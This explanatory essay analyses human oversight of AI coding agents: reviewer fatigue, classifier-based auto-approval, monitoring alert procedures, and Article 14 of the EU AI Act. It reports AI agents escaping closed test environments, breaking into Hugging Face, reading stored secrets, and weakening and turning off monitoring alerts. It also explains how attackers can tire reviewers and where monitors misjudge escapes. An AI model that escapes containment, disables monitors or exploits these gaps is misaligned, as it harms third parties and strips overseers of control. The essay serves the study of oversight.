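An agent that asks for approval more often can be less safe if reviewing harmless actions makes people worse at spotting dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation based on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model or a set of fixed rules gave each action a risk score, and the agent asked a simulated reviewer about every action scoring above a threshold.

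In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching a dangerous action then falls by 2 percentage points with each review, until it levels off at 20 percent after 65 reviews. When the agent asked about every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it asked about 64 percent of actions, even though the reviewer never saw some of the dangerous ones. With a reviewer whose accuracy began to fall only after 50 reviews, asking about 72 percent of actions worked best, and 22 percent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39 percent when the agent asked about every action.

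An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. If the agent asks for approval of 88 percent of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews, after which the simulated reviewer misses the malicious action 40 percent of the time. If it asks for approval of 26 percent, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions to begin tiring the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down in this way.

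Turan acknowledges that these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve that nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangers from the beginning. The case for asking less often depends on whether each extra question lowers the chance of catching the next danger, so a reviewer's poor performance is not by itself a reason to do so.

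The testers' results allow a rough comparison. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, four of them dangerous, and a reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that. A reviewer who sees all 200 actions will catch an average of 0.32 of the four dangerous ones. If a filter sends the reviewer only 40 actions, including three of the dangerous ones, the average rises to 0.51. Fewer prompts improve the result, but more than three of the four dangerous actions still get through on average. If the filter blocked those 40 actions itself, it would stop three dangerous actions but also block 37 harmless ones.

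### Letting software answer the prompts

According to Anthropic's account of how it built Claude Code's auto mode, some actions need no review, such as reading files or editing them within the project. An AI classifier checks the rest and allows or blocks each one. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

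The classifier first runs a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the fast check flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. The slower check cut this to 0.4 percent, but the two together missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to.

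If one in every 1,000 actions reaching the classifier were dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only 17 percent of its blocks would be right. A driver who received alerts like that would soon distrust them. But most of the classifier's false alerts go to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Agents don't get alert fatigue, so the classifier can be wrong far more often than a system that alerts people could.

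In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3 percent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users choose the mode themselves and may keep manual approval for riskier work.

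Automatic review became the starting mode for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The change seems reasonable for ordinary coding, since the realistic alternative is a person who approves nearly everything, but it would be worse for someone who reads each command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

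### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Alerts to on-call staff can fail even when somebody reads them promptly. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills escaped their closed environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report shows that OpenAI had received relevant warnings weeks before the break-in.

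| Date | What staff learned | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a server outage, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the server | They took the server offline, revoked the agents' access and restricted its replacement; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
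| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved and blocked the test completely |

An internal OpenAI team had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

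The alert on 27 June reached the on-call staff two weeks before the break-in, and they found the source. They then had to decide whether the activity was serious, and some suspicious network traffic may have looked normal in a test of hacking skills. But a test can usually resume after a pause, while a break-in can't be undone, so by the threshold rule for raising alerts, even a small chance of a break-in justified a pause.

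On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first moves to stop the test. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents had already read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

### When doubt stops the agent

In its August report, OpenAI set out a new procedure for alerts from software that monitors its agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

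Under the new procedure, staff would have had to justify continuing the 27 June test, which kept running because nobody had established a reason to stop it. They couldn't have shown that the alert was false, because it was true, so they would have had to pause the test if the monitor had rated the alert severe enough to page them. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the 12:03 alert would have come well before the agents read the stored secrets.

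An agent can still do a lot in an hour, and the hour starts only when the monitor surfaces the activity, which may be some time after the agent acts. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its most important training runs at least every 30 minutes. An action just after one check could go unexamined for half an hour, bringing the possible delay to about 90 minutes. The procedure can limit how long an agent goes on doing damage, but preventing it from sending a file outside the company in the first few seconds requires a block on the action itself.

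Frequent false alerts would also weaken the procedure. An engineer woken by a false alarm every night will probably start to declare alarms false more quickly, which would bring back approval fatigue in another form. OpenAI tries to prevent this by using several layers of software to check an alert before it pages anyone, but a mistake in any layer can keep a real alert from reaching a person.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The monitor detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. If the second half-hour started when the reviewer did, the run should have paused about 48 minutes after the agent got out.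 OpenAI also found similar cases whose severity its monitor had underrated. In some, the monitor had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that it hadn't got out.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, and then expanded its monitoring. It also replayed the July incident with the new monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in the replay the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction of an incident it had already studied, and it shows only that the alert would have come early, as the alert of 27 June did. The September case is better evidence of what happens after an alert, and it shows that the stop was slow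 even though detection was fast.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that every research job must check before it can get more output from a model. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that Control Room halts a job within 35 seconds of receiving a stop instruction, and that all jobs lose access to models if the service fails. That design is safer than Air France 447's stall warning, which went silent when its measurements became unusable. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. OpenAI said in August that it was also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. Control Room could do this, since monitoring software can send it stop instructions.

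The alerts also have to stay on. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had weakened and turned off alerts from one of its monitoring systems (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

### Improving human review or relying on it less

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision needs, because reviewers get out of practice, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. The damage may also affect future agents. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work and train the next model on it, tired reviewers will reward plans that are easy to skim, and the model may learn to produce them.

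They want developers and employers to design for the overseer as carefully as they design the agent. Reviewers could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting its changes, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. Employers could schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to check whether reviewers still notice them. They could also avoid appointing reviewers who benefit when the agent's work is approved.

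Several of these ideas fit the evidence from other fields. Planted errors, for example, measure attention far better than an approval rate does. The evidence that agents erode people's abilities is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on early research into brain activity during essay writing, and the feedback loop is a prediction. Their reply to the objection that people will adapt is that agents are improving faster than people can adjust, which is plausible but unproven.

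Requiring more effort at each prompt also adds to the reviewer's workload. If a reviewer gets 200 prompts a day and spends another 30 seconds answering a question on each, the daily total rises from 100 minutes to 200. Many Claude Code users already avoid prompts, and some would surely avoid slower ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They also propose limiting which actions need approval, and the other measures depend heavily on doing so.

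Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, doubts that repeated approval can work for long. He says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that people reviewing an agent's actions do a good job at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compares this to alert fatigue among hospital nurses.

Amazon's alternative is to make a person responsible for what an agent does without requiring that person to approve every step. Each agent has its own identity, logs record on whose behalf it acted, and whoever deployed it is accountable for an outage it causes. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent has limited permissions. These rules and permissions can prevent harm, and responsibility gives people a reason to set them up carefully. But holding someone responsible can't restore a deleted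 database, and it seems unfair if that person could not realistically have seen the problem coming. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people can intervene in time only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility.

Brandwine agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that a person clicking "approve" all day is a weak safeguard, but they disagree about whether better design can make human review effective. For routine actions, the evidence favours Brandwine's more sceptical view. Anthropic's testers did badly even at the start of a session, so breaks and rotation would have helped them catch only some of what they missed. For a few important decisions a day, the measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose are practical and worth trying.

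### Asking by stakes and reversibility

Both approaches require somebody to decide which actions justify interrupting a person. A common answer is to ask only when an action could do serious harm or can't be undone. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends human oversight for such actions and for requests whose intent is unclear, and warns that too many approval requests make reviews worse.

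| Action by a coding agent | If it is wrong | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file in the project | The user restores the old version | Let it run and keep a record |
| Changes a setting on a test server | Colleagues lose some time | Let it run and send a notice |
| Sends data to an unfamiliar website | The data can't be recalled | Block it automatically |
| Deletes old customer records | The records may be gone for good | Wait for approval |

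If ten of the 200 daily actions need approval, the operator can spend five minutes on each and use only half of the original 100 minutes. The agent could also use those five minutes to explain what it would delete, why, and whether a backup exists.

Sorting the actions correctly is difficult. Turan had an AI model judge the 125 actions in the roles of three different reviewers. It rated 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer, but only 45 as the cautious one. The stakes also depend on details that an agent can get wrong. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a program's code. The agent started deleting the shared copies, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. An agent that misjudges what an action will do may also misjudge whether to ask about it, so a separate program should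 decide whether to ask.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. Most coding agents would fall outside the high-risk category, but an agent that ranked job applicants would probably be within it.

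These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. Article 14 doesn't specify how many decisions one person may oversee or how long they should have for each. A company could give its reviewer a stop button and a training course, then send them 200 prompts a day. Whether that counts as effective oversight would depend on evidence the Act doesn't specify, such as how many planted errors the reviewer catches late in the afternoon.
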